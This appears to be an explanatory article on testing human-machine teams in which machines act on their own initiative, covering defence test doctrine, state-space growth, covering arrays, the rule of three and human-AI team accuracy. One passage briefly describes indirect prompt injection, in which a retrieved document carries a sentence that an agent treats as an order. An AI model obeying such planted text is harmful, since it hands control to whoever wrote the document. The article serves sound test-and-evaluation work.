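# Testing Human-Machine Teams in Which the Machine Acts on Its Own Initiative

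## What changes when the machine under test acts as a teammate?

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more machines that share a task and depend on each other's actions to complete it. A machine on the team may be a supervised tool, which acts only within a narrow function or on a person's command, while the person stays responsible for judgement. Or it may be an active autonomous agent, which perceives, reasons and chooses actions on its own initiative while it works with people. Engineers have much less experience testing agents than tools, and many of their test methods rely on conditions that an agent can break.

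Most of the literature comes from defence testing and human factors research, which studies how people's abilities and limits interact with the rest of a system. The vocabulary is largely military, but little of the reasoning depends on weapons.

### The conventional test

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testing, which generates data about a system's behaviour under stated conditions, from evaluation, which judges those data against stated criteria. It separates both from the decision to field a system, which usually rests with an authority outside the test organisation. The test article is the specific component, system or group of systems under examination. Test evidence comes from one article under one set of conditions, so it supports a claim about the system in service only as far as that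 article and those conditions match the ones in service.

Defence programmes distinguish developmental from operational testing. Developmental tests guide and check a design while engineers are still building it, and they rely on physical measurements such as velocity or response time. Operational tests establish whether typical users can accomplish missions with the system. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) points out that this is more a matter of judgement than of measurement. The paper was written for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit corporation that runs research centres for the US government. The concept of operations is the plan for who does what, when, and with what authority while the system is in use.

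*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) divides the planning of any test into four steps. Testers identify the tasks the system is for, the measurable outcomes of those tasks, the conditions likely to affect the outcomes, and a set of test points that lets them draw inferences across those conditions.

An anti-lock brake can serve as an example, with invented numbers. The engineers require that, under full braking, the car stop within a set distance and still respond to the steering wheel in at least 95 per cent of stops. They list the factors that could change the result, say three speeds, four road surfaces, two loads and two states of tyre wear. That makes 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations, few enough to test them all. With more factors, they could use a statistical design to choose a subset of combinations that still separates the factors' effects. Test drivers then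 make the stops, and analysts compare the results with the threshold. If the true success rate were only 95 per cent, the chance of n independent stops without a failure would be 0.95ⁿ, which drops just below 0.10 at n = 45. One successful stop at each of the 48 combinations therefore supports the claim with a little over 90 per cent confidence.

Training comes last, with drivers learning to press the pedal hard and keep pressing only after the engineers have finished the design. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the traditional programme as a "waterfall" of separate stages: early research, the vendor's own tests, developmental tests, operational tests and follow-on tests after acceptance. The Department now wants these stages to overlap, mainly because complex software keeps changing after the hardware is settled.

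### From anti-lock brakes to active partners

The conventional test suits the brake because of how the brake makes decisions. Sparrow and colleagues divide machine decision-making into perception, reasoning and selection. Perception turns sensor signals into an account of what is present. Reasoning works out what that account implies, including what is likely to happen next. Selection picks a course of action. They prefer "selection" to "decision" because a machine makes decisions at every stage. Before it can reason about an object, for example, it has to determine whether a signal indicates any objects, and if so, what kind and how many. People do this without noticing, but designers have to build each step into a machine, through explicit instructions or training. The stages are not always clearly separate (a single neural network that turns camera images into steering commands has no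 obvious boundaries between them), and Sparrow and colleagues use the division as an aid to thought.

A fatal accident in March 2018 shows why the division is useful. A self-driving test car operated by Uber struck a pedestrian crossing a road at night, away from any crosswalk. Early reports suggested that the car had detected her but taken no evasive action. Sparrow and colleagues listed the possible reasons. The software might have mistaken her for something harmless, such as a plastic bag, or misjudged where she was in relation to the road, both of which would be errors of perception. It might have predicted that she would be out of the way in time, an error of reasoning. Or it might have recognised the hazard correctly and left the response to the safety driver, because alarms of that sort were so often false. These failures look the same from outside the car, but each needs a different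 repair. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that the software had detected her more than five seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, an error of perception that carried over into its reasoning, so that it never predicted her path correctly.

An anti-lock brake leaves little room for such a chain of errors. A sensor monitors the wheels, the software compares the reading with a threshold, and the system either pumps the brake or does not. Sparrow and colleagues put smart cruise control and hands-free parking in the same class. Ordinary testing is effective for these systems because they have few dimensions, not because the stakes are low, since a failed brake can kill. Machines at the other extreme combine many kinds of input, maintain an internal model of the world, and work out possible courses of action without a predefined list. The number of distinct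 situations such a machine can be in quickly exceeds what any test programme can cover.

In active teaming, person and machine share perception, reasoning and selection in real time. IDA describes one research example, the Autonomous Squad Member, a small ground robot that carries supplies for infantry in a simulated environment and makes its own way towards a rally point. Its choices depend on the surroundings, the results of its earlier actions, its remaining resources and its estimate of the soldiers' current state. It also shows the soldiers its plans, its reasoning, the outcomes it projects and its interpretation of what they intend. Because the soldiers' behaviour affects the robot's choices and the robot's display affects the soldiers' behaviour, a test that holds either side fixed leaves out part of what it is meant to examine. Sparrow and colleagues say that timing and psychology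 add "orders of magnitude" to the complexity of assuring such a system. That figure is an expert judgement, not a measurement, but it is hard to dispute that the complexity increases.

Labels are a poor guide to whether a machine is a tool or an agent. Porter and colleagues recount that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center once asked acquisition programmes to report whether they involved AI. None replied, though the Center's own count ran to several hundred. Budgets and politics may partly explain the silence. Porter and colleagues propose looking instead at which decisions the machine makes: whether it sets goals or constraints, defines the current situation, or chooses the next action. Their definition of autonomy (anything that makes decisions from environmental information within a specific task) would probably include anti-lock brakes if read literally, so testers must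 rely mainly on the list of decisions to separate tools from agents. Richard and colleagues add initiative. In their account, a proactive system is given an objective but not told how to accomplish it, and it pursues that objective instead of only responding to events.

### Why the concept of operations becomes part of the design

The designers of a conventional system can leave much of the concept of operations to its users. An artillery unit, for example, can rewrite its drills without modifying the gun. When the machine is an active partner, its software determines part of the concept of operations, including when the machine alerts the person, when it waits for an answer, and which hazards it leaves to somebody else. The design therefore limits how the person and the machine can work together. Sparrow and colleagues conclude that the concept of operations becomes "in part a feature of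 design", and that designers have to decide what type and level of operator trust to aim for.

Their clearest example is the Tesla Autopilot of the time. Its radar gave many false alarms for stationary objects while the car was moving. To avoid constant and possibly dangerous braking, the designers had the system ignore these detections and left drivers to watch for stationary obstacles. In two incidents, cars on Autopilot then ran into the back of stationary fire engines at high speed while the drivers were distracted and had their hands off the wheel. The system probably behaved as its designers intended, but the plan failed because it relied on drivers to stay alert for long periods with nothing to do, which nobody is good at.

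A better sensor would help, but the IDA paper argues that the role must also change so that the machine's rates of false alarms and missed hazards are compatible with a job a person can do reliably. Until both error rates are acceptably low, it argues, the best design will generally not be the one that gives the driver the least to do. Engineers, however, tend to automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the person.

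Somebody has to try out the working arrangement with real operators, or people very like them, while the design can still change. In 2018 Sparrow and colleagues found no theory that could tell a designer in advance which arrangement would work, so designers had to rely on early experiments. This had not improved much by September 2025, when the Department of Defense still described its models and measures for human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature". Testers therefore have to ask during development whether typical users can accomplish the mission, a question that has long belonged to operational testing. The test article now also includes the plan and the people who follow it, so a new rule about when the machine should interrupt its operator is as much a change to the article as a new sensor.

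### How much the person does

The most common way to describe the person's role is by their position relative to a control loop. With a human in the loop, the machine recommends an action and a person must approve or reject it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts on its own while a person monitors it and steps in when something goes wrong, as when an operator watches a fleet of warehouse robots and can shut them down. With a human out of the loop, the machine operates without oversight or intervention.

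One machine can pass through all of these modes in a single mission. The Department of Defense gives the example of a ground vehicle that drives itself on clear roads, pulls over when it detects a construction crew, waits for a remote operator to steer it through, and then resumes driving itself. Testers have to examine each mode, the transitions between modes, and the case in which the design expects a person to respond and nobody does.

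These terms specify who authorises an action, but not whether person and machine are working to the same plan. On that question, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) draws a finer distinction in its guidance on machine learning, which sorts aviation AI into levels. At Level 0, the AI only gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions. At Level 1, it assists a person's analysis or decision-making. At Level 2, it takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3, it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

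EASA's guidance for Level 1 and 2 applications divides Level 2 into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). In cooperation, the AI helps the user reach the user's own goal. It follows a division of tasks fixed in advance and reports back on what it has done, and the two need not share an understanding of the situation. In collaboration, the person and the AI pursue a shared goal, maintain a shared understanding of the situation, and can change both the strategy and the division of tasks as they go, so communication between them is essential.

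Cooperating and collaborating machines call for different tests, but terms like "in the loop" and "on the loop" don't distinguish them because both operate under human oversight. For a cooperating machine, testers can take the division of tasks as given and check that each side does its part. For a collaborating machine, they have to make the division change during the run and check whether the person and the machine are still working from the same one.

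That text is Issue 02 of the agency's concept paper, from March 2024. The newest version is Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) released for a ten-week consultation that closed on 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent, and to more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

Other authors use the same words differently. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey of the field, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) describe human-machine collaboration as less close than human-machine teaming. They reserve "human-autonomy teaming" for partnerships in which the machine has high autonomy and a distinct role. EASA's "collaboration" is closer to their "teaming". Testers cannot check whether an operator and a machine "collaborate" unless the test plan specifies what that means.

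### What conventional tests take for granted

Richard and colleagues reviewed 26 documents on the testing, assurance or certification of autonomous and AI-enabled systems, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies. They extracted 240 test practices and identified what each one assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, which fall into four groups.

- The system can be specified: testers can describe its possible behaviour, its inputs and its connections to other systems well enough in advance to derive test cases.
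- The system stays stable: repeated trials sample the same process, the evidence holds until somebody declares a change, and the objective does not shift.
- The system can be understood from its parts: a component that behaved one way in isolation remains a reliable guide to its behaviour inside the whole.
- The system can be supervised: an operator has an accurate enough picture of it, and the awareness, authority and time to prevent unacceptable behaviour.

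The brake easily meets the first three, and its range of action is so narrow that it hardly needs the fourth. The calculation with 45 stops implicitly relied on them by treating every stop as an independent draw from the same brake. A machine that carries memories from one run to the next does not give independent draws, and after a month in service it may no longer be the same machine that passed the trial. The trial results remain true, but the argument from them to a claim about the machine in use is weaker, and an assurance case has to state that argument in writing.

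Richard and colleagues inferred the strain on each assumption from the known properties of agents and the stated logic of the methods, without running experiments. They also did not assess how to demonstrate that a system can be supervised, which matters most for a human-machine team. Demonstrating this requires studies with human subjects, which were outside the practices they had collected.

### Teammate or tool

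Several of these researchers assume that an active machine should count as a team member. Sparrow and colleagues want designers to model such systems "as partners rather than as tools", and Chen and colleagues write that machines must act as teammates and not as "mere tools". Both contrasts carry assumptions that have long been disputed.

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, by Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues (2004), is the classic statement of what a machine must do to count as a teammate. It derives its requirements from how people coordinate, which depends on a tacit agreement to work together, maintain a common understanding, and repair that understanding when it breaks down. A machine team player must be predictable to its partners and open to redirection. It must make its own status and intentions clear and pick up the signals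 by which others show theirs. It must also model what the others are trying to do, take part when goals need renegotiating, help direct attention to what matters, and keep the effort of coordination down. The list is a programme of research more than a description of any machine of the time.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks it is a mistake to describe machines as teammates. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he urges designers to think of intelligent machines as powerful tools and remotely operated devices instead. He argues that computers are not people and cannot carry responsibility, so calling them teammates blurs who answers for the result. Designers who use the metaphor are also tempted to imitate human abilities instead of exploiting the very different strengths of computers. Shneiderman also denies that more automation has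 to mean less human control. For example, a phone camera sets focus and exposure by itself, while the photographer frames the picture and decides when to take it.

The two positions lead to different test plans. On Klein and colleagues' view, coordination needs testing. A tester would change the goal halfway through a mission to see whether the machine abandons the old plan, load the operator with work to see whether the machine holds back messages that can wait, or push the machine towards its limits to see whether it warns the operator early enough to help. Porter and colleagues suggest starting from the methods that behavioural scientists and sports statisticians already use to evaluate human teams. On Shneiderman's view, a tester would examine control by checking whether the operator can see what the machine is doing, predict the effect of a command, and stop or reverse an action in time.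 The tester would also check whether an investigator could work out from the records what happened and who was responsible.

Both sides of the dispute over the word "teammate" want the machine's state to be visible and its course correctable, so a test programme can begin there without choosing between them. They disagree over whether to test the machine's understanding of the person separately. The machine's design is a better guide to this than the word "teammate", because a machine that keeps no estimate of the person's state has none to test. The supply robot does choose its actions partly from an estimate of the soldiers' state. If that estimate is wrong, the robot can go to the wrong place even when every control works, so its testers have to check the estimate whether or not they call the robot a teammate.

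## How fast does the number of situations to test grow?

The anti-lock brake had only 48 combinations of test conditions. An active partner has many more, because its behaviour depends on its own internal state and the person it works with as well as on the surroundings. The state space is the set of all distinct situations the team can be in, and coverage is how much of that space the tests represent. Code coverage is a different measure, the share of a program's code that runs during a test. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that good code coverage does not necessarily mean the tests represent the situations the whole system will meet.

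### A count for one small team

In an invented example, ten features of the environment affect a supply robot like the Autonomous Squad Member, including light, rain, slope, ground surface and the number of bystanders. If testers describe each feature at three levels, such as day, dusk and night for light, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations.

Five more factors, again at three levels each, might describe the robot's own condition: its battery charge, the quality of its position fix, the state of its camera, its radio link and its estimate of how tired the soldiers are. They raise the number of combinations to 3¹⁵, about 14.3 million. Another five describe the operator and the division of authority: the operator's workload, attention, experience with the robot and willingness to rely on it, and who currently chooses the route (the operator, the robot, or the robot subject to approval). The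 total is then 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion.

At one run a minute, day and night, testers would need more than 6,600 years to try them all. A simulator that completed a thousand runs a second would finish in about 40 days. But nobody can speed up a real operator, so those runs would have to use a computer model of the person.

These combinations are only starting positions. During a mission the robot reaches a series of decision points, and what happens at one affects the next. With ten decision points and four possible actions at each (continue, wait, take another route, ask for help), there are 4¹⁰ sequences, about one million. If the operator can accept each action, override it or fail to answer, each decision point has 4 × 3 = 12 outcomes and there are 12¹⁰ sequences, about 62 billion. Each sequence could begin from any of the 3.5 billion starting positions, which gives about 2 × 10²⁰ possible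 missions. The fast simulator would need almost seven billion years to run them all.

The count depends heavily on how finely testers divide each factor. With two levels instead of three, the twenty factors give about one million combinations, and with four levels they give about 1.1 trillion. Some combinations may also be impossible. The 3.5 billion figure therefore illustrates how the number grows and is not a property of the robot.

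The Department of Defense estimated in September 2025 that an autonomous system could easily face billions or even trillions of combinations of conditions. It lists ten kinds of weather factor, from temperature to sun angle, along with terrain, background traffic, the adversary's actions, and the number and roles of teammates. Distances and timing multiply the total further. The estimate is a rough order of magnitude, but modest assumptions are enough to reach it. If each factor has three levels, 19 factors produce more than a billion combinations and 26 produce more than a trillion.

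### Does sharing the work with a person make the growth faster?

Sparrow and colleagues call this multiplication "state-space explosion" and write that it is even faster when a machine shares perception, reasoning and selection with people. The worked example only partly supports their claim.

Factors describing the person increase the number of starting positions no faster than other factors do. The five factors for the operator and the division of authority have three values each, so they multiplied the count by 3⁵ = 243. The five machine factors had done the same, as would five more weather factors with three values each.

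The number of sequences, however, grows faster when the operator's responses are included. Each decision point multiplies the count by 12 instead of 4, so there are three times as many sequences after one decision as there would be without those responses, and 59,049 times as many after ten.

That result holds only if the operator can give any of the three responses every time. If the operator departs from "accept" at most once in the mission, the total drops from 62 billion to about 22 million. If a rule fixes the response to every action, the total falls back to one million. If the operator also forbids two of the robot's four actions throughout the mission, only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences remain, far fewer than the robot had alone. Sparrow and colleagues are right about teams in which both partners can change the plan as they go, but a person with a narrow, scripted role can reduce the number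 of situations to test.

### Measured growth in models of human operators

Researchers have produced counts of this effect through formal verification, in which engineers describe a system in a mathematical language and then prove or refute a statement about it, such as "the pump never delivers a dose that nobody prescribed". In model checking, a program does this by searching every state that the model can reach. If the statement is false, the program returns a sequence of steps that leads to the failure. Some researchers add a task model of the operator, which breaks the job into activities and single actions, with conditions for starting, repeating and finishing each one.

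In a doctoral thesis, *Using Task Analytic Behavior Modeling*, Bolton (2010) applied the method to a hospital pump that gives patients pain medication. At first, the operator in the model could press any button at any time, and the program visited about 78.8 billion states to verify one safety property of a much simplified pump. When Bolton replaced this operator with one who followed the procedures in the pump's documentation and training materials, the number fell by 98 per cent, to about 1.5 billion. Most sequences of button presses are not part of any procedure, so most of the states became unreachable.

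The smaller space took longer to search than the larger one, 10.6 hours compared with 129 seconds. The task model had added 48 variables that recorded where the operator was in each procedure. Bolton had simplified the pump, for instance by cutting the longest delay between doses from 240 minutes to 60, because the program ran out of memory on the same property in a fuller version. The pump is simpler than a robot that plans its own route.

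The number of states also grows with the number of tasks. In *Improving the scalability of formal human–automation interaction verification analyses*, Bolton, Zheng and colleagues (2016) built artificial models in which the operator had between one and ten identical tasks. Each task had two optional activities, which the operator could do in any order or at the same time. This arrangement produces the most states. They counted the states under an older way of encoding the tasks and under a more compact one of their own.

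| Operator's tasks | States, older encoding | States, leaner encoding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 92 | 18 |
| 2 | 1,640 | 64 |
| 4 | 308,000 | 480 |
| 6 | 45.2 million | 2,816 |
| 8 | 5.96 billion | 14,848 |
| 10 | 740 billion | 73,728 |

Each extra task multiplied the number of states by 11 to 18 in the older encoding and by 2 to 4 in the leaner one. For ten tasks, the leaner encoding cut the search time from about 12 hours to 1.6 seconds, but the number of states still grew exponentially with the number of tasks.

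Human error has a similar effect. Bolton and colleagues also modelled three procedures that an air traffic controller and two pilots could use to pass on a change of heading. When they allowed up to three miscommunications instead of none, the number of states in the leaner encoding rose 626-fold, 266-fold and 282-fold. The space is therefore smaller when an operator sticks to a procedure than when tasks are optional or errors are possible. None of these models includes a machine that acts on its own initiative, so the case that such machines make the space grow faster still rests mainly on arithmetic like that of the supply robot.

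When a model is small enough to search, model checking can find failures that few testers would think to script. Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass (2011), in *Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction*, modelled a driver with cruise control approaching a traffic light. The program found a sequence in which the driver behaves normally but still runs a red light. The driver sets the cruise control, then speeds up to let another car merge behind. The light turns yellow, and the driver takes a foot off the accelerator to roll to a stop. The car slows at first, so the driver waits. But the cruise control is still on and holds the car at the set speed, so it enters the intersection on red. When the researchers added a cruise control indicator to the model and had the driver check it, the program found no such sequence.

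The proof applies only to the model, in which speed had just a few levels and the driver could perceive everything the car displayed. Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass wrote that the techniques of the time could handle only about half a dozen continuously varying quantities, so modellers usually reduced speed or distance to a few levels.

### Choosing a small share of the combinations

Testers who work with real equipment have long used design of experiments to learn from a small number of runs. They vary several factors at once in a planned pattern and fit an equation to the results. For twenty factors at three levels, the equation might have a constant, a straight-line term and a curved term for each factor, and one term for each of the 190 pairs of factors. That is 1 + 20 + 20 + 190 = 231 coefficients, which testers could in principle estimate from 231 well-chosen runs. They could then calculate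 the expected result for each of the other roughly 3.5 billion combinations.

The calculation is reliable if the response is fairly smooth, meaning that small changes in conditions change the result only slightly and combinations of three or more factors have little additional effect. A car's stopping distance behaves roughly this way, but software that combines many inputs often does not. The Department of Defense gives the example of a trained vision component that might learn to stop for a certain shade of red instead of for stop signs. Two runs could then match on every planned factor and end differently because a bystander in one wore a red jacket. Operators also introduce abrupt changes, because taking control half a second later may be too late to prevent a collision.

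Sparrow and colleagues conclude that design of experiments cannot guarantee adequate coverage of such a space. The Department of Defense nevertheless recommends statistical test design for all autonomous systems. The two positions are compatible because a good design still lets testers get the most information from a limited number of runs and see which factors have large effects, even though they cannot assume that nothing unusual happens between the points they tried.

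Covering arrays do not require a smooth response. Testers choose a strength, say two, and build a list of runs in which every combination of levels of any two factors appears at least once. Four factors at three levels have 81 combinations, but nine runs are enough to cover every pair:

| Run | Light | Surface | Radio link | Operator's workload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | day | road | good | low |
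| 2 | day | grass | patchy | high |
| 3 | day | mud | lost | medium |
| 4 | dusk | road | patchy | medium |
| 5 | dusk | grass | lost | low |
| 6 | dusk | mud | good | high |
| 7 | night | road | lost | high |
| 8 | night | grass | good | medium |
| 9 | night | mud | patchy | low |

Whichever two columns the reader picks, all nine pairs of levels are there.

The team with twenty factors needs at most 64 runs to cover every combination of levels for every pair of factors. There are 190 pairs with nine combinations each, or 1,710 combinations to cover. A random run includes any particular one with probability 1/9, so 64 random runs miss an average of 1,710 × (8/9)⁶⁴, or about 0.91. Because this average is below one, at least one set of 64 runs must cover them all. The same argument gives a limit of 274 runs for every combination of three factors. Careful construction usually requires fewer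 runs, though according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the smallest possible number is generally unknown. The savings are still large with more levels and larger combinations. In NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)*, twenty factors at six levels need 6,015 runs to cover every combination of four factors, compared with 3.7 quadrillion runs to test every combination of all twenty.

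NIST reports that for most software, testing combinations of at most six inputs is enough to find all the errors. For the twenty factors, strength six needs at most about 12,500 runs. A program that finishes in milliseconds can complete that many quickly, but with a real operator, at half an hour a run, they would take more than 6,000 hours. Lower strengths can easily miss the failures that matter for a team. The Autopilot collisions with fire engines involved at least four conditions together: the system was in control, the obstacle was stationary, the speed was high and the driver was distracted. A random set of 64 runs would miss a given combination of levels of four three-level factors about 45 per cent of the time.

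Testers also have to list every factor and its levels before they can build the array, so it leaves out factors nobody would think to list, such as the colour of a bystander's jacket. It also leaves out the order of events unless testers make that a factor. Running each combination once provides little evidence when the operator or the machine can act differently under the same conditions.

### Random trials and the rule of three

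Testers who sample situations at random don't need a list of combinations, and the number of trials they need doesn't depend on how many situations are possible. If they draw situations in the proportions in which the team will meet them, the share of failures in the sample estimates the share in service. A thousand such trials are as informative about a team with 10²⁰ possible situations as about one with a million.

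The difficulty is knowing how often each situation will occur in service. Suppose a robot fails one time in ten in fog at night and never fails otherwise. If fog at night makes up 1 per cent of test situations, testers will see a failure rate of about 0.1 per cent. If it makes up 20 per cent of situations in service, the real rate is 2 per cent, twenty times as high. More trials in the same proportions will not correct the error.

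Sparrow and colleagues expect these proportions to be unknown for autonomous systems, even without an adversary. An adversary who learned about the fog would attack in it. Users also change the proportions. According to the Department of Defense, the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, was meant for fixed targets such as buildings until crews worked out how to use it against moving vehicles. When the machine is an active partner, it and the operator also help determine which situations come up, so a new rule for when the robot asks for help can make the old sample unrepresentative.

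Rare failures are a problem even when the proportions are right. As with the brake, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than p, testers need enough successful trials to bring that chance down to 0.05. For small p, this takes about 3/p trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This gives the rule of three, which says that after n trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

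For the brake's limit of 5 per cent, the approximate answer is 60 stops and the exact one is 59. The earlier figure of 45 was for 90 per cent confidence. A limit of one failure in a million requires about three million trials without a failure. At an hour each, these would take more than 340 years of continuous testing. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials. The trials must also be independent, and repeated trials by the same crew are not, because people learn from one trial to the next.

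Engineers faced this problem long before autonomous machines. Sparrow and colleagues point to military systems that contain explosives or other energetic materials, for which the accepted chance of a catastrophic failure is typically below one in a million or one in ten million. Engineers combine tests with analysis to argue that such a system is dependable, since nobody demonstrates so low a chance of failure by trials alone. For explosives, much of that analysis relies on well-understood physics and chemistry. A learned component may have no comparable model, which would make the same kind of argument weaker.

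### When the machine chooses its inputs and tools

All the counts so far start from a list, such as twenty factors, four actions or three responses. Testers may have no such list for an agent built on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that can write, plan and operate other software. Richard and colleagues explain that such an agent decides during the run which sources to consult and which tools to use. The results become part of its next input. Testers therefore need to judge the trajectory, the whole sequence of actions and responses in a run. For such an agent, they could not fill in the 12 in the supply robot's formula, 12¹⁰, because each call to a tool may contain any text the agent composes. The 10 is also uncertain, because the agent decides how many steps to take.

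Testers can still set the scenario and limit the available tools, but this gives them only partial control. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, an agent builds up a picture of shipping at sea and chooses which sensor platforms to query based on the gaps it perceives. If testers reduce visibility to see how the agent copes, it may respond by consulting different sources. If its picture then gets worse, testers cannot easily tell whether the reduced visibility or the change of sources is to blame.

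The usual checks on inputs are also weaker. Testers can confirm that a temperature reading is a number within the permitted range, but a document that an agent retrieves may be well formed and still contain a sentence that the agent treats as an order, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. The list of connections may go out of date, because some agents can add tools or delegate work to other agents after the test.

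Testers often reduce the number of tests by sorting cases into classes and trying one example from each. Richard and colleagues show how this can go wrong with two proposals from a military planning agent. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other reassigns the unit that screens the main force an hour before that force moves, leaving the main force exposed when it is most vulnerable. Both proposals reassign a unit, so a simple classification puts them together, and testers who picked the first would learn nothing about the second.

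Recent work defines which trajectories are permissible instead of listing inputs. For the planning agent, a rule might be that it never reassigns a screening unit without the commander's approval. This one rule applies to an unlimited number of trajectories, including those that turn out well despite a dangerous step. It makes each run easier to judge, but testers still have to produce enough different runs to find out whether the agent follows the rule.

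### When many situations can share one test

Most of these situations may be equivalent or irrelevant, which would reduce the number of tests needed. If the robot's sensors and motors work equally well across the whole temperature range, and the heat does not affect the operator, then three levels of temperature can be treated as one. Two situations are equivalent for a given safety property if, whatever happens next, the property holds in both or fails in both, so one test can cover a whole group of equivalent situations.

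The objection has merit. Bolton and colleagues reduced 740 billion states to 73,728 by dropping variables and intermediate steps that did not affect anything outside the model of the operator. In the supply robot's case, showing that ten of the twenty factors do not matter would reduce the starting positions from 3.5 billion to 59,049. If only three of the ten decision points could affect safety, the 62 billion sequences would shrink to 12³ = 1,728. Combining the two reductions would leave about 100 million runs, which the fast simulator could finish in a little over a day.

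The Department of Defense recommends a practical version of this reduction, in which testers first run large batches of cheap simulations on separate components. They then drop the conditions in which the machine is certain to fail or succeeds easily, and save the expensive tests for the rest. Simulations can cover so many cases only because they simplify, as the guidebook acknowledges, so a dangerous condition that looks easy in the simulator may never be tested live. Searching directly for failures carries less of this risk, but it does not tell testers how much of the space they have covered.

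Treating situations as equivalent makes coverage feasible when engineers can justify the grouping from the design. They may manage this for a machine with few inputs and no memory, working with an operator who follows a fixed procedure. It is much harder when the machine has learned its behaviour from data or carries information over from earlier events. In the cruise control example, the car slows down at first after the driver's foot comes off the accelerator, whether the cruise control is on or off. Testers who grouped situations by what they could see from outside would have put these two together. But if the cruise control is on, the car runs the red light instead of stopping.

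If the design does not justify the grouping, testers can make a narrower claim. Richard and colleagues call this a bounded mission envelope. The supply robot's testers might vouch for it only on dry roads, in daylight and with a trained operator. Fixing ten of the twenty factors this way leaves 59,049 starting positions, as many as if the testers had shown that those ten factors do not matter. But the claim then holds only while the team stays within these limits, and somebody has to check that it does.

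## Why do separate tests of the person and the machine fail to predict the team?

A team's results depend partly on how each partner uses the other's work, and testers can't observe that by testing one partner alone. Separate tests of the person and the machine therefore aren't enough to calculate how well the team will do, although they would require far fewer combinations. For the supply robot, testers would try 14.3 million combinations for the surroundings and the robot, and 243 for the operator and the division of authority, instead of 3.5 billion for everything together.

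### Two missing quantities

Suppose a machine gives the right answer in 90 per cent of cases, and a person sees each answer before making the final decision. Let *a* be the share of the machine's correct answers that the person spoils, and *b* the share of its wrong answers that the person repairs. Team accuracy is then:

0.9(1 − *a*) + 0.1*b*

If *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.5, the team is right in 0.855 + 0.05 = 90.5 per cent of cases, slightly more than the machine alone. If *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.3, it is right in 0.765 + 0.03 = 79.5 per cent. The machine is identical in both cases, and testing it alone measures only its accuracy of 0.9. Tests of the person alone can't measure *a* or *b*, because both describe what the person does after seeing the machine's answer.

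The more accurate a machine is, the harder it is for a person to improve its results by checking them. Suppose a machine is right in 90 per cent of cases, and the person spoils a share *a* of its correct answers and repairs a share *b* of its errors. The person improves the results only if 0.1*b* is greater than 0.9*a*, so *b* has to be more than nine times *a*. If the machine is right in 99 per cent of cases, *b* has to be more than 99 times *a*. A person who spoils 2 per cent of that machine's correct answers therefore makes the results worse, even if they repair every one of its errors.

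Knowing how accurate the person and the machine are alone gives only a rough idea of how accurate the team will be. Suppose the person is right in 80 per cent of cases and the machine in 90 per cent, and that in the team the person always settles on either the machine's answer or the one they would have given unaided. If the machine errs only on cases the person also gets wrong, both are right in 80 per cent of cases and at least one is right in 90 per cent. If their errors never coincide, both are right in 70 per cent and at least one is right in every case. The team could therefore score anywhere from 70 to 100 per cent, depending on how much their errors overlap and whose answer the person picks when the two differ. Testers can measure the overlap by giving both partners the same cases separately, but they have to run the team to find out how the person chooses.

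Real results vary in the same way. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, discuss an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and pool of participants for several tasks, with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. People identifying birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, better than either alone. By the formula above, the bird group must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors, and the hotel group must have replaced at least 5 per cent of its correct answers with wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

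### Combined results from 106 experiments

That comparison comes from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare experiments that used different scales, the researchers converted each difference to Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

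People working with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.64, but worse than the better of the two partners alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The gain over people alone is less impressive than it looks because, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, many studies gave people an AI more accurate than they were, so they could have improved by always following its advice.

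The averages combine very different results. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that 97.7 per cent of the variation came from real differences between experiments rather than chance. The kind of task explained some of this variation. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better partner (−0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, it did slightly better (+0.19). The creation result came from only 34 comparisons and might be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Which partner was better alone also explained some of the variation. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer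 made no significant difference on average.

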